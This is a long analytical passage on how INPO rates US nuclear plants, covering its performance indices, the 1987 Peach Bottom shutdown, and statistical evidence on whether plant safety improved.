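Reference energy is what the plant would produce at full power throughout the period. Planned losses come mainly from refuelling outages, and unplanned losses from breakdowns and outages that last longer than expected. The forced loss rate covers only breakdowns and other forced losses, expressed as a share of what the plant could have produced outside its refuelling outages.

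Three indicators record how often standby safety systems are out of service. One covers the auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators if the main pumps stop. Another covers the emergency power supply, usually diesel generators, and the third covers the high-pressure pumps that inject cooling water into the core. These indicators show whether the equipment is ready to work, and simulator exercises help show whether a crew would use it correctly.

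Collective dose is the total radiation dose to everyone who works at the plant. If 800 workers receive an average of 100 millirem each, the collective dose is 80,000 millirem, or 80 person-rem. Another indicator covers leaks from fuel rods, which show up as radioactivity in the cooling water. Others cover impurities in the water that could damage metal over time. The industrial accident rate is the number of ordinary workplace accidents per 200,000 hours worked that lead to death, lost working time or restricted duties.

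### From ten measures to one score

WANO combines ten measures into an index with a maximum of 100 points, and INPO has a similar index. A plant gets full points for a measure if it reaches a set value, and further improvement earns no more points. The Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation lists these values for its two plants in its *2025 Benchmarking Report*.

Suppose that Millbrook's 1,000-megawatt reactor ran at full power for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. It was shut down for 600 hours for refuelling and 160 hours after one automatic scram. The main calculations are:

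scram rate = 1 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.875

capability factor = (8,760,000 − 600,000 − 160,000) ÷ 8,760,000 × 100 = 91.3%

forced loss rate = 160,000 ÷ (8,760,000 − 600,000) × 100 = 1.96%

For simplicity, each measure in this example is worth ten points. For the capability factor, the score falls in a straight line from ten points at 92 per cent to zero at 82 per cent. For every other measure in which Millbrook falls short, the score drops to zero at three times the value that earns full points. WANO uses its own weights and averages some measures over two or three years. OPG's reactors are also a different type from American ones, so some values for an American plant may differ.

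| Measure | Value for full points | Millbrook | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams per 7,000 critical hours | 0.5 or less | 0.875 | 6.25 |
| Capability factor | 92% or more | 91.3% | 9.32 |
| Forced loss rate | 1% or less | 1.96% | 5.20 |
| Collective dose (person-rem) | 80 or less | 100 | 8.75 |
| Auxiliary feedwater out of service | 2% or less | 0.5% | 10 |
| Emergency power out of service | 2.5% or less | 1% | 10 |
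| High-pressure injection out of service | 2% or less | 0.3% | 10 |
| Radioactivity from fuel leaks (microcuries per gram) | 0.0005 or less | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Water chemistry indicator | 1.01 or less | 1.00 | 10 |
| Industrial accidents per 200,000 hours | 0.20 or less | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **89.52** |

The single scram and the week of repairs that followed lowered Millbrook's score on three measures. Without them, the plant would have scored 98.75.

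### Whether the numbers reward safety or output

Millbrook's score shows why the index might worry someone who cares mainly about safety. Suppose its managers see a doubtful reading and wonder whether to shut the reactor down. A shutdown would lower the forced loss score and perhaps the capability factor, on top of the cost of lost electricity. If they wait and nothing goes wrong, the plant keeps its points. Some utilities have linked part of their executives' bonuses to INPO's measures, which can add to the temptation to keep running.

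OPG's results show that output also matters a good deal in the real index. In 2024 its Darlington plant earned full points on all seven safety measures but scored only 74.74 overall. It must have lost the other 25.26 points on the remaining three measures, which cover forced losses, capability and water chemistry, so together these must be worth at least a quarter of the index. Darlington had scored 89.40 the year before. According to OPG's *2025 Nuclear Performance Scorecard*, its annual forced loss rate rose from 1.44 to 12.07 per cent.

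A plant's score can also change because the formula changes. The score for OPG's other plant, Pickering, rose from 81.20 to 84.95 over the same period, and OPG attributes the plant's improved position mainly to new definitions and weights.

What an indicator counts also affects how crews behave. WANO's index includes only automatic scrams, so it does not directly penalise a crew that shuts a reactor down by hand when something looks wrong. But a crew could also keep an automatic scram off its record by shutting the reactor down moments before the automatic system would. The NRC's scram indicator counts both manual and automatic scrams, which removes this loophole but gives crews a reason to hesitate before shutting a reactor down by hand.

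Good figures can also distract from a rare but much larger danger. BP, the oil company, said in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, but in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) reports that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, but had neglected the hazards of the process itself. INPO's measures are better suited to catching such neglect because they include the condition of fuel and emergency equipment, but they can still miss a danger that nobody has thought to measure.

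INPO's main answer is that safety and reliability usually go together. Pate argued in 1986 that plants with high availability, few scrams, few significant events and low radiation doses are generally well run and can be expected to have ample safety margins. NEI explains that when equipment fails less often, the plant produces more electricity and its safety systems are more likely to work. Fewer scrams also mean fewer sudden changes that could start an accident.

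The argument is good when applied to faults that stop a plant or soon will, but much weaker for slow damage that does not affect output until very late. According to NEI's own analysis, safety equipment also spent slightly more time out of service because plants began doing more maintenance while running, partly to shorten their outages. NEI estimates that fewer equipment failures more than made up for this. As an industry organisation, it has an interest in that conclusion, although it used the NRC's data and risk models.

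Besides using the index, INPO sends evaluators to watch work that may never show up in the figures, and it judges a plant's sustainability separately from its results. This makes the system harder to game, but it still depends on people reporting their mistakes. The consultant Tony Muschara (2021) warns in his slides for an oil industry webinar, *Origins of H&OP in the Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, that nuclear workers may see a mistake as a sign of weak professionalism. If so, some of them will be reluctant to admit one.

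### Why a private rating matters

INPO cannot fine a utility or take away its licence, and the public does not see its ratings, but chief executives take the ratings seriously. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told reporters in 2010 that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately" (Claims Journal, 2010). He was publicly praising his own industry's institution, but there are several reasons to believe him.

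Utility chief executives know how each other's plants have done. Rees describes an annual closed meeting at which INPO's president showed them the ratings of every plant, with the names of the utilities. Executives whose plants had done well received recognition there, in front of colleagues who also knew which plants had done badly. Since INPO's board consists mostly of utility chief executives, a poor performer could not easily dismiss the criticism as coming from officials who had never run a plant.

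This meeting is central to what Rees means by communitarian regulation. In his account, changing how companies behave requires both a shared fate and a clear idea of what a responsible operator does, which he calls an industrial morality. INPO turns this idea into written standards and uses evaluations to show who falls short. Pressure from respected colleagues then makes executives want to improve, and in time they come to regard the standards as their own. Rees thinks this can influence things that government rules do not, such as how seriously senior managers take maintenance.

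The theory helps explain why utilities did not leave the work to others. The chief executive of a company that ignored INPO would lose the respect of a small group of people he met regularly. This pressure would probably work less well in an industry with thousands of firms, or one where firms stood to gain from a rival's failure.

But utilities also have financial reasons to listen to INPO. In 1980 INPO's directors could say only that membership would probably affect a utility's insurance. NEIL now requires the utilities it insures to belong to INPO. According to INPO's *Our Partners*, NEIL pays for damage to property, decontaminating and dismantling a plant, and losses when its electricity supply is interrupted. NRC rules require the owner of a large reactor to carry about $1 billion of property insurance if it is available on reasonable terms, so losing NEIL's cover would be a serious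 problem.

A poor evaluation can cost a utility money even if it stays in INPO. NEIL's members have authorised INPO to send their evaluation reports to the insurer, which reviews them for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant. According to INPO's account in the NRC report, the results also affect premiums. The insurer therefore sees more of the evaluations than the public does, and it has its own money at stake.

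A bad rating can also damage a manager's career. The results go directly to the chief executive, who must explain them to the board. INPO also briefs utilities' boards when invited, so a plant manager may not be able to control what the directors learn. Where bonuses depend on INPO's measures, poor performance also affects the manager's pay.

It is hard to say how much of INPO's influence comes from peer pressure and how much from money, careers and fear of the NRC, because utilities face all of them at once. Rees relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry, who may prefer to say they acted out of professional pride. But the financial pressure is itself partly peer pressure, because the utilities own NEIL and its rules are partly another way for them to put pressure on one another.

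If a utility does not respond, INPO can increase the pressure in stages. INPO's chief executive first speaks to the utility's chief executive. INPO can then go to the utility's board of directors, or the utility may have to appear before INPO's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would put the utility's insurance at risk. Suspension is awkward to use because it could cut a struggling plant off from the people best placed to help it.

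## Peach Bottom, 1987: how INPO dealt with a failing utility

INPO went through most of these stages with the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, on the same river as Three Mile Island. The plant had two working reactors of about 1,100 megawatts each, licensed in 1973 and 1974. INPO criticised the plant privately from January 1985. The NRC shut it down in March 1987, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988.

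Outsiders can follow the case closely because the NRC later released a twelve-page letter from Pate, INPO's president, to the company's directors, with years of private correspondence attached. Pate was trying to convince the directors that their managers had failed, so his account is one-sided. But the file includes some of the company's replies, and in the covering letter the company accepts full responsibility and says only that Pate raised "no new substantive issues".

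### Two years of private warnings

INPO's fourth evaluation of Peach Bottom, in December 1984, found that performance was declining. At the exit meeting, the team told chief executive Lee Everett and chief operating officer John Austin that managers and supervisors showed a "pervasive unwillingness" to correct poor work. Plant managers thought head office might overrule them if they enforced higher standards.

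INPO came back a year later, sooner than normal. Its evaluators listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their jobs, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. INPO had evaluated 44 other plants since its previous visit and given only three of them a 5. Pate told Everett that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

The company's managers came to the exit meeting on 7 January 1986 ready to dispute the findings. They won the argument on four or five, and the discussion then focused on those. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett again. He said that even if a fifth of the 431 items were wrong, Peach Bottom would still have far more than most plants, and that the company was using its knowledge "to defend the status quo". He predicted that nothing would change until Everett personally admitted that change was needed. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting, that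 his managers had challenged the findings to help INPO improve its inspections, and that he would not rest until INPO rated Peach Bottom among the best.

The company drew up improvement programmes, but the problems continued. In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods while starting a reactor. INPO had warned its members about such errors in 1983. The training coordinator had added a later INPO report about them to the operators' reading list, but an engineer had removed it. INPO's reviewer did not think poor training was a major cause of the error. In April 1986 an INPO team watched a technical adviser kick the operator of a running reactor behind the knee and, on another occasion, throw a pad of paper at the operator. The supervisors who saw this did nothing.

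In October 1986 INPO found some progress and raised the rating to 4. The number of open findings had fallen only from 26 in 1984 to 25 in 1985 and 23 in 1986.

### The shutdown order

Late in 1986 the company put six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors, on the operating shifts to make the crews more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the crews' conduct to the company's management, without result, and then to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, a week after receiving the information, the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one reactor that was running and to keep both reactors shut until it had approved a recovery plan.

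Operators had been sleeping on duty. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, reports that they had also left the control room area unattended at times. Witnesses in the company's internal investigation described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Some of these stories came from a single witness, but the NRC concluded that inattention had been widespread and gone on for a long time.

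INPO's evaluators had not discovered that operators were sleeping on duty. They had noticed some operators reading unauthorised material, and they had raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown order. Crews knew when an evaluation was coming and could easily stay awake for the two weeks it lasted.

The NRC's inspectors had done little better, although they were based at the plant. *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records an unproven, third-hand claim that an operator had twice had to wake one of them. Thomas Murley, who ran the NRC's reactor office, described a clearer warning in a briefing for Maryland's members of Congress. In June 1985, an inspector had seen an operator leaning back at the controls with his eyes closed. The operator said he had only been trying to make the inspector think he was asleep.

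### From the chief executive to the board

After the order, Everett asked Pate to form a panel of outside experts. Pate chose one person from INPO and four managers from other utilities with strong nuclear records. The panel met the company's senior managers in June and September 1987, and both times objected that the managers would not accept head office's share of the blame. Between those meetings, the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that it had not properly reviewed with the panel. In the plan, the company mostly blamed the plant and conceded only that head office had been slow to see how serious the problems were. The plan also required psychological assessments of the operators, who Pate said could reasonably ask why their managers did not need them too.

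On 28 August Pate briefed a committee of the company's board, at the committee's request. He said that the NRC might well approve the plan, but that any improvements were "not likely to be sustained" because head office had not changed.

The NRC was harder to satisfy than Pate expected. At a public meeting on 14 September, its chairman, Lando Zech, told Everett that the problems in corporate management were "just as serious" as the operators' mistakes. In October the agency put off further review of the plan until the company revised it.

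INPO evaluated the plant again that autumn and returned it to category 5. In one control room, 22 of the 23 drawings the team checked were out of date. According to Pate, Everett responded to the team's presentation of the results of its visits by asking why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. Austin agreed to share them only after a long telephone call from Pate.

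Pate wrote to the directors on 11 January 1988. He called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but traced it to a "lethargic and defensive corporate organization". Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, he wrote, but nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He recommended holding senior people accountable and bringing in several outsiders. He supplied a copy for every director and asked the company to share the letter with its insurer (NEIL), the other utilities that owned part of the plant, and the NRC's chairman.

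Austin resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that on 7 March the company named Joseph Paquette as president and Corbin McNeill as head of its nuclear business, and said that Everett would retire. But the company's announcement said Everett would remain on the board and chair its executive committee.

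The new managers revised the recovery plan in April, partly in response to Pate's letter, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The NRC accepted the plan in October. That month INPO told the company that its operators needed more practice on the simulator. Two days later the company postponed the restart to the second quarter of 1989, though it may have had other reasons for the delay.

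When James Curtiss, an NRC commissioner, visited in March 1989, about half the new managers had come from outside the company, and the company had stopped promoting people by seniority. The NRC approved the restart in April, and one reactor began returning to full power after two years shut down. The agency lifted its shutdown order in October, which allowed the second reactor to restart.

### What moved the company

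INPO spent almost 27 months trying to persuade the chief executive through exit meetings, letters and private conversations. Within ten months of the NRC's order, it had also involved executives from other utilities, a committee of the board and finally the whole board. The released letters show no sign that INPO tried any of these further steps before the order.

This delay matters because others who could have put pressure on the utility already had the information. INPO sent its evaluation reports to the utility executives on its board, and Philadelphia Electric had authorised it in November 1984 to send them to NEIL. So the peer pressure and insurance described earlier were both available when the plant received its first 5. Pate's chronology includes no action by the insurer or INPO's board before the shutdown.

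Philadelphia Electric put the cost of the shutdown at $58 million for 1987 alone. Three Mile Island Alert cites a newspaper estimate of about $250 million in total, including $168 million for replacement electricity and $46 million in penalties from the state. A company spokesman had given a figure of $300 million. Utilities normally hoped to pass such costs on to customers, but Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) shows that officials were objecting to this within months. Three of the plant's part-owners also sued.

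The NRC's ordinary penalties were tiny by comparison. Gallo's *Enforcement History* lists serious enforcement actions at Peach Bottom going back to April 1981, and in June 1986 the agency fined the company $200,000 for operator errors. After the shutdown it proposed another $1.25 million, about 0.5% of the $250 million estimate. Years of smaller penalties had worked no better than INPO's letters. NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) reports that Paquette agreed the shutdown had been necessary, but as a new chief executive who needed permission to restart, he had a strong incentive to agree.

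But Everett and Austin stayed in charge for more than nine months after the shutdown order, through Zech's public criticism and the NRC's refusal to go on with their plan. Austin resigned about three weeks after Pate's letter, and the company announced Everett's retirement about five weeks after that. The directors were already looking for an outsider to lead the nuclear business, so they might have replaced the two men anyway. The letter probably made it happen sooner, because in it the industry's own institute directly blamed the company's top management. Without the shutdown, though, the directors would have had much less reason to listen.

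### Whether INPO's pressure depended on the NRC

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees argues that INPO's private pressure works because the NRC has the power to close plants, which INPO lacks. A utility that ignores INPO's advice risks having to deal with the NRC, so the NRC's power strengthens INPO even when the NRC takes no part in the discussions.

Peach Bottom supports most of this argument. Philadelphia Electric asked for the panel only after the NRC had acted, and Pate's request that the company show his letter to the NRC's chairman was powerful because the NRC would decide when the plant could reopen. But the NRC could have closed the plant at any time in 1985 and 1986, and the company still did not change. The regulator's power was therefore not enough unless the company also believed the regulator would use it. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) similarly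 concludes from several nuclear accidents that a strong, independent regulator is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Critics can also fault INPO's handling of the case. In January 1986 INPO believed that the plant's problems could combine to reduce the margin of safety against a serious accident, but the reactors stayed in service for more than a year afterward. INPO did not tell the public about its concerns and did not fully inform the NRC. By October 1987 it had a procedure for asking a utility to shut down a plant without an adequate safety margin, but Pate's chronology mentions no such request to Philadelphia Electric before the shutdown order. After the shutdown, INPO still preferred that the company keep its evaluation reports from outsiders and asked for advance notice if it gave any to the NRC. In September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor ordered both the company and INPO to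 release their files. The company appealed, and the state gained access to confidential material only through an agreement in February 1989.

This criticism is strongest on behalf of the people living near the plant, who could not have known that the industry's own inspectors considered it one of the worst in the country. It does less to explain why the NRC acted late, because the agency's own assessment in June 1986 described complacent operators and defensive managers in terms very close to INPO's. Publishing the ratings might not have exposed the sleeping operators either, since the last rating before the shutdown was an improvement. Still, if INPO had published the plant's rating of 5 in January 1986, the directors, the part-owners and the state would have seen it two years before they received Pate's letter.

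### What changed, and whether it happened again

INPO was becoming more forceful before the shutdown. According to slides published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority and made its members more accountable. By October 1987, after a report from the industry's oversight committee, INPO was urging all chief executives to show their plants' ratings to their boards. If Everett had done this in January 1986, the directors would have known about the problem more than a year before the NRC's order.

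The CSIS slides also describe a formal process for following up poor results, which can go as far as the utility's board and lead to changes in its leadership. This is close to what Pate improvised at Peach Bottom, but other executives were already strengthening the process, so the case was not its only source. Ellis, a later president of INPO, lists confidentiality, tough language, numerical grades and insurance rates among the things that make utilities accountable, so INPO did not conclude that it should publish its findings. In March 1988, however, the NRC told Philadelphia Electric to send it any information about the restart that the utility gave INPO, along with the results of INPO's next evaluations.

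It is hard to say how often INPO has intervened like this. Pate and Ellis described other shutdowns and delayed starts to the oil spill commission, but outsiders have no comparable file of letters to check them against. In July 1988 the NRC was also keeping reactors shut at Pilgrim in Massachusetts and at Browns Ferry and Sequoyah in the South until their owners improved, and much less is known about INPO's part there. The public record is skewed towards failures, because a utility that gives in after a private letter has no reason to tell anyone.

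## Whether INPO made American plants safer

American nuclear plants run far better than they did when INPO opened in 1979. They produce more electricity, shut down unexpectedly less often and report fewer faults. Many people in the industry give INPO much of the credit, and so does Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, the government agency that regulates the industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him as saying that today's safety and reliability are "possible because of what INPO does". Nieh knows the industry well but is not neutral, because he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections.

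Plants could also have improved for other reasons. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, crews gained experience, some weak plants closed, and about half the reactors passed to owners with more to gain from keeping them running. Every utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO throughout this period, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

### How much plants improved

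The average capacity factor rose from below 60 per cent in the 1970s to 92.3 per cent in 2018, according to NEI's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, that rise adds at least 2.8 million megawatt-hours a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance* dates the rise from 80 to 90 per cent to shortly after 1996, so plants had already made most of the gain.

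Scrams became less frequent early on. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, followed 47 plants that were in commercial operation before 1976. Their figures imply that the average plant had more than five unplanned outages a year that began with a scram in the late 1970s, and fewer than two a year between 1986 and 1991.

The longest consistent series covers the faults that plants must report to the NRC, such as running outside their technical limits or finding damage to a safety system. All plants have had to follow the same reporting rules since 1984. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that the typical reactor filed about five reports a month in the mid-1980s and has filed about one every three months since 2001. Benson compared each reactor with its own past and estimated that reports fell by 97 per cent between 1984 and 2020. The NRC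 revised the reporting rules in January 2001, but the steepest fall came before that. In 2024 the whole industry filed 165 reports, fewer than two per reactor (Hunter 2025, in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

More serious events are rare. The country's roughly 104 reactors activated their safety systems about 25 times in the 2007 financial year, according to an NRC fact sheet. According to a later NRC fact sheet, the average number of significant events per year has been almost zero for more than 25 years, and workers' radiation exposure is a small fraction of its 1985 level. *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025. The other five had one or two problems of low safety significance to fix.

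Several of these series start in 1984 or 1985, when INPO was about five years old. They can show that plants kept improving while INPO was inspecting them, but not whether the improvement began when INPO did. The outage and capacity factor figures are more useful for that question because they go back to the 1970s.

### Why the accident record cannot settle the question

The most direct sign of better safety would be fewer accidents, but the United States has had too few for a useful comparison. By March 1979, its commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years and had one core meltdown, at Three Mile Island. In the nearly 48 years since then, the number of reactors has averaged close to 100, which adds about 4,700 reactor-years, with no core meltdowns.

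Suppose the risk of a meltdown never changed. The single accident would then have been equally likely to happen in any of the 5,200 reactor-years, and the chance that it would fall within the first 500 is:

500 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 9.6%

The exact counts matter little. With 450 reactor-years before the accident and 4,500 after it, a single meltdown would fall in the earlier period about 9 per cent of the time even if plants had not become any safer. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5 per cent before they treat a difference as real. Reaching 5 per cent would take about 9,500 reactor-years without a meltdown after Three Mile Island, which means roughly another 50 years with today's 95 reactors.

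It is tempting to make the record look much more conclusive. One meltdown in 500 reactor-years suggests a rate of one in 500, and at that rate the later period should have had about nine more. The chance of having none would be:

e^(−4,700 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.008%

The mistake is to treat one accident as a good measure of the earlier risk. Rasmussen's 1975 study had estimated one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. If that was right, Three Mile Island was very bad luck, and the chance of no meltdowns afterwards was:

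e^(−4,700 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 79%

Whether the later record is evidence of a big improvement therefore depends on the starting risk, which nobody knows. If that risk was high, the record would be almost impossible without a big improvement, but if it was low, the record is what anyone should have expected.

The answer also depends on what counts as a meltdown. In 1966 some of the fuel melted at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. Including Fermi 1 puts two accidents in the early period, and the chance that both would fall there if the risk had never changed drops to about 1 per cent. Fermi 1's design was very different from that of the water-cooled reactors INPO inspects, which is a good reason to leave it out. But a result that changes this much with one more accident is a poor basis for judging an institution.

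Even a large improvement would be hard to see in the accident record. If the risk had been one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years and stayed there, the chance of none since 1979 would be about 39 per cent. If the risk had fallen to a tenth of that, the chance would be about 91 per cent. A record without meltdowns is therefore only 2.3 times as likely if the risk fell tenfold as it is if the risk stayed the same.

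### Which indicators say something about safety

Because accidents are so rare, the case for improvement has to depend on the performance indicators, some of which are much more directly related to safety than others.

The capacity factor mainly measures output. Utilities raised it partly by running reactors longer between refuellings, which produces more electricity without necessarily making an accident less likely. They also moved more maintenance to times when reactors were running, which raises output even though it takes some safety equipment out of service. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, traces much of this to an NRC maintenance rule that took effect in 1996, and objects that workers take apart equipment showing no sign of trouble.

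Unplanned scrams are more closely connected to safety. As David and colleagues explain, a scram at high power puts sudden mechanical and thermal stress on the plant, which can break something else while the crew is dealing with the first fault. A scram also relies on safety systems that could fail. If scrams become routine, crews may stop following the emergency procedures carefully.

But a plant can have few scrams and still be close to a serious accident. Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that melted, had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage before the accident of the 47 plants in that study. It had the same weakness in its relief valve, but this had not led to frequent outages.

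The NRC's count of accident precursors comes closest to measuring the risk of core damage. Analysts calculate how likely an actual event was to end in core damage, given what had already failed. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two emergency generators is out for repair. The analysts would estimate the chance that the second generator and any remaining backups would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was one in a million or more.

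In 2024 the NRC's analysts dismissed 141 of the 165 event reports at the first stage and examined the other 24 as potential precursors. Hunter notes that both numbers had risen but were still close to historical lows. This is better evidence about safety than the capacity factor, but the calculation relies on a model of the plant and can cover only problems that somebody has noticed. The corrosion that workers found at Davis-Besse in 2002 had been growing for years without appearing in any count.

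Estimates of risk can also fall without anything changing at the plant. NEI cites an EPRI study that found American plants to be almost 100 times safer than the NRC's safety goals require, while studies in the 1980s and 1990s had found only a modest margin. But NEI says this is partly because the risks were always lower than people had thought. Some of the difference therefore comes from better calculations, and INPO should get no credit for that part.

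These indicators make it likely that plants became safer as well as more productive, since fewer scrams, faults and demands on safety systems mean fewer chances for an accident to begin. But we cannot tell from them how much the risk of a meltdown fell. Reports fell by 97 per cent, but most were minor, and the risk of a disaster need not have fallen by the same proportion.

### The best study of the first decade

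David and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure what changed after Three Mile Island. They studied all 5,349 periods of operation, or runs, that began at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, and recorded how each one ended. A run could end in a planned outage, such as one for refuelling, or an unplanned one, which usually followed an equipment failure or an operator's mistake.

Simply counting outages can mislead, and dividing by the hours a reactor ran, as INPO does for scrams, only partly solves the problem. A reactor is more likely to stop in the first days after a restart, and again after a very long run. The researchers therefore estimated the hazard, which is the risk that a reactor will stop unexpectedly at a given moment if it has kept running until then. In simplified form, their model is:

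h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(a + bx)

Here t is the time since the run began, and h₀(t) is the pattern of risk that all plants share over a run. The number a is estimated separately for each plant in each of three periods, so it shows whether that plant got better or worse. The term bx adjusts for how recently the plant had refuelled, how long its last outage had been and whether it was in its first year.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
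|---|---|---|---|
| Average run before any outage (days) | 26.1 | 32.9 | 53.3 |
| Share of outages due to operator error | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

By the last period the average risk had fallen by 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 54 per cent. The fall was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant got significantly worse. Palisades in Michigan had the highest risk before the accident, at 2.13 times the average. Its risk fell to 0.89 on the same scale.

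Peach Bottom, the plant the NRC shut down in 1987, was one of the exceptions. Its two reactors had risks of 1.27 and 1.11 before the accident and about 0.95 each in the last period, and neither drop was statistically significant. By then the average plant had a risk of 0.51. This fits INPO's low opinion of the plant and shows that a plant could belong to INPO for a decade without improving much.

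The researchers considered two other explanations for the overall fall. One was experience. Plants usually get better as they age, but earlier research had found that this improvement slows sharply after about ten years. In this study it sped up after 1985, when most of the plants were entering their second decade or already well into it. That is hard to explain by experience and fits the reforms better, since new training programmes, simulators and control room changes took years to complete.

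The other possible explanation was that operators had become more willing to keep running when something was wrong. The researchers thought this unlikely, because reactors scram automatically when they go outside set limits and the NRC was watching those limits closely. Some plants did install better instruments that allowed them to relax the limits slightly, which would have prevented some unnecessary scrams. But preventing those also improves safety, because each scram puts stress on the plant.

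Their argument that the reforms worked also relies on which plants improved. Of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. One would expect this pattern if INPO and the NRC had concentrated on the worst plants. But one would also expect it from regression to the mean, since a plant that had a few unlucky years in the 1970s would probably look better later even if nobody changed anything.

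The researchers rejected that explanation because chance should have made the best plants get worse, and they did not. This argument is not fully convincing, because if all plants were improving, regression to the mean would make the best plants improve less but not necessarily get worse. The estimates for individual plants fit that pattern, with a typical fall of about 58 per cent among the worst 15 and 40 per cent among the best 15. Chance cannot explain why the average fell by half, but it may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

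The study's main limitation for judging INPO is that it treats the reforms as one package. It describes them as led by the NRC, which had expanded its inspections and in the late 1980s kept several plants shut for years. INPO had covered the same plants since the end of 1980, so the study could not separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

### Closures and stricter licensing

Benson's figures show that very little of the fall in event reports came from closing bad plants, which can improve an industry's average without any plant getting better. Reactors that closed before 2000 had filed about 9.4 per cent more reports than those still running in 2021, and reactors that closed between 2000 and 2020 had filed about 8.5 per cent more. If a quarter of all reactors filed 9 per cent more reports than the rest, closing them would lower the average number of reports by only about 2 per cent, so the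 remaining reactors must have improved a great deal.

New reactors do not explain it either, since Benson found no sign that those that opened later filed fewer reports.

Benson's main subject was government regulation in the 1970s, before INPO existed. During that decade, protesters, courts and politicians broke up the "uranium triangle", the close relationship between the utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and the congressional committee that oversaw it. Congress split the commission and later abolished the committee. The average time to get an operating licence rose from about 21 months, for licences issued before a major court ruling in 1971, to about 82 months, for those that utilities applied for after the ruling.

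To see whether the extra scrutiny was worth it, Benson compared 115 reactors that were running in the same years, allowing for differences such as age, size and ownership. A reactor whose operating licence had taken 1 per cent longer to review filed about 0.4 per cent fewer event reports. At that rate, the increase from 21 to 82 months corresponds to a fall of about 42 per cent:

(82 ÷ 21)^−0.4 ≈ 0.58

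The link held up in several versions of the analysis, but Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the difference. The time taken to review a construction permit, for example, was not linked to later performance. The study also does not directly test the effect of separating nuclear promotion from regulation, because it compares reactors by review length, not by which agency did the review.

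If the link is causal, some of the good performance that people credit to INPO came from decisions the government made before a plant opened. But the length of a reactor's licence review is fixed before the reactor starts running, so it may explain why one reactor did better than another, but not why the same reactor filed 97 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984.

Another of Benson's findings is more encouraging for INPO. A reactor tended to file fewer reports when others of almost the same design did, and this link was much weaker among less similar reactors. Benson takes this as a sign that operators learn from plants like their own. INPO exists partly to spread such lessons, although groups of owners with the same type of reactor also share them. The link may also arise because similar reactors develop the same faults at the same time.

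### What happened when plants changed hands

From the late 1990s, many states stopped setting electricity prices according to a utility's costs, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. These new owners lost money every hour a reactor stood idle, whereas customers had often paid for a utility's outages under the old system.

This gave economists a comparison group, which they lacked for INPO's founding. They could subtract the change in performance at the unsold plants from the change at the sold plants over the same years. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as new NRC rules, would then cancel out.

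Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, used 40 years of data on individual reactors. Picker (2011), summarizing the study, reports that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency. Most of the gain came from fewer days of outages, and it was similar across reactor types, makers and ages. Davis and Wolfram valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, replicated the finding that reactors produced more after they were sold.

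INPO inspected both groups of plants, so this comparison cannot show how much it helped either. But the study does show that INPO had not brought every plant close to its best, because a stronger financial incentive still made a large difference after almost two decades of peer pressure. The new owners had also each bought many plants, and by the time of the study three companies controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company with a large fleet can compare its own plants and move good managers between them, much as INPO tries to do for the whole industry.

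The sales also explain only a small part of the rise in the capacity factor. A gain of 10 points at about half the reactors would raise the national average by about five points, roughly a sixth of the increase of more than 32 points since the 1970s. The sales came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s.

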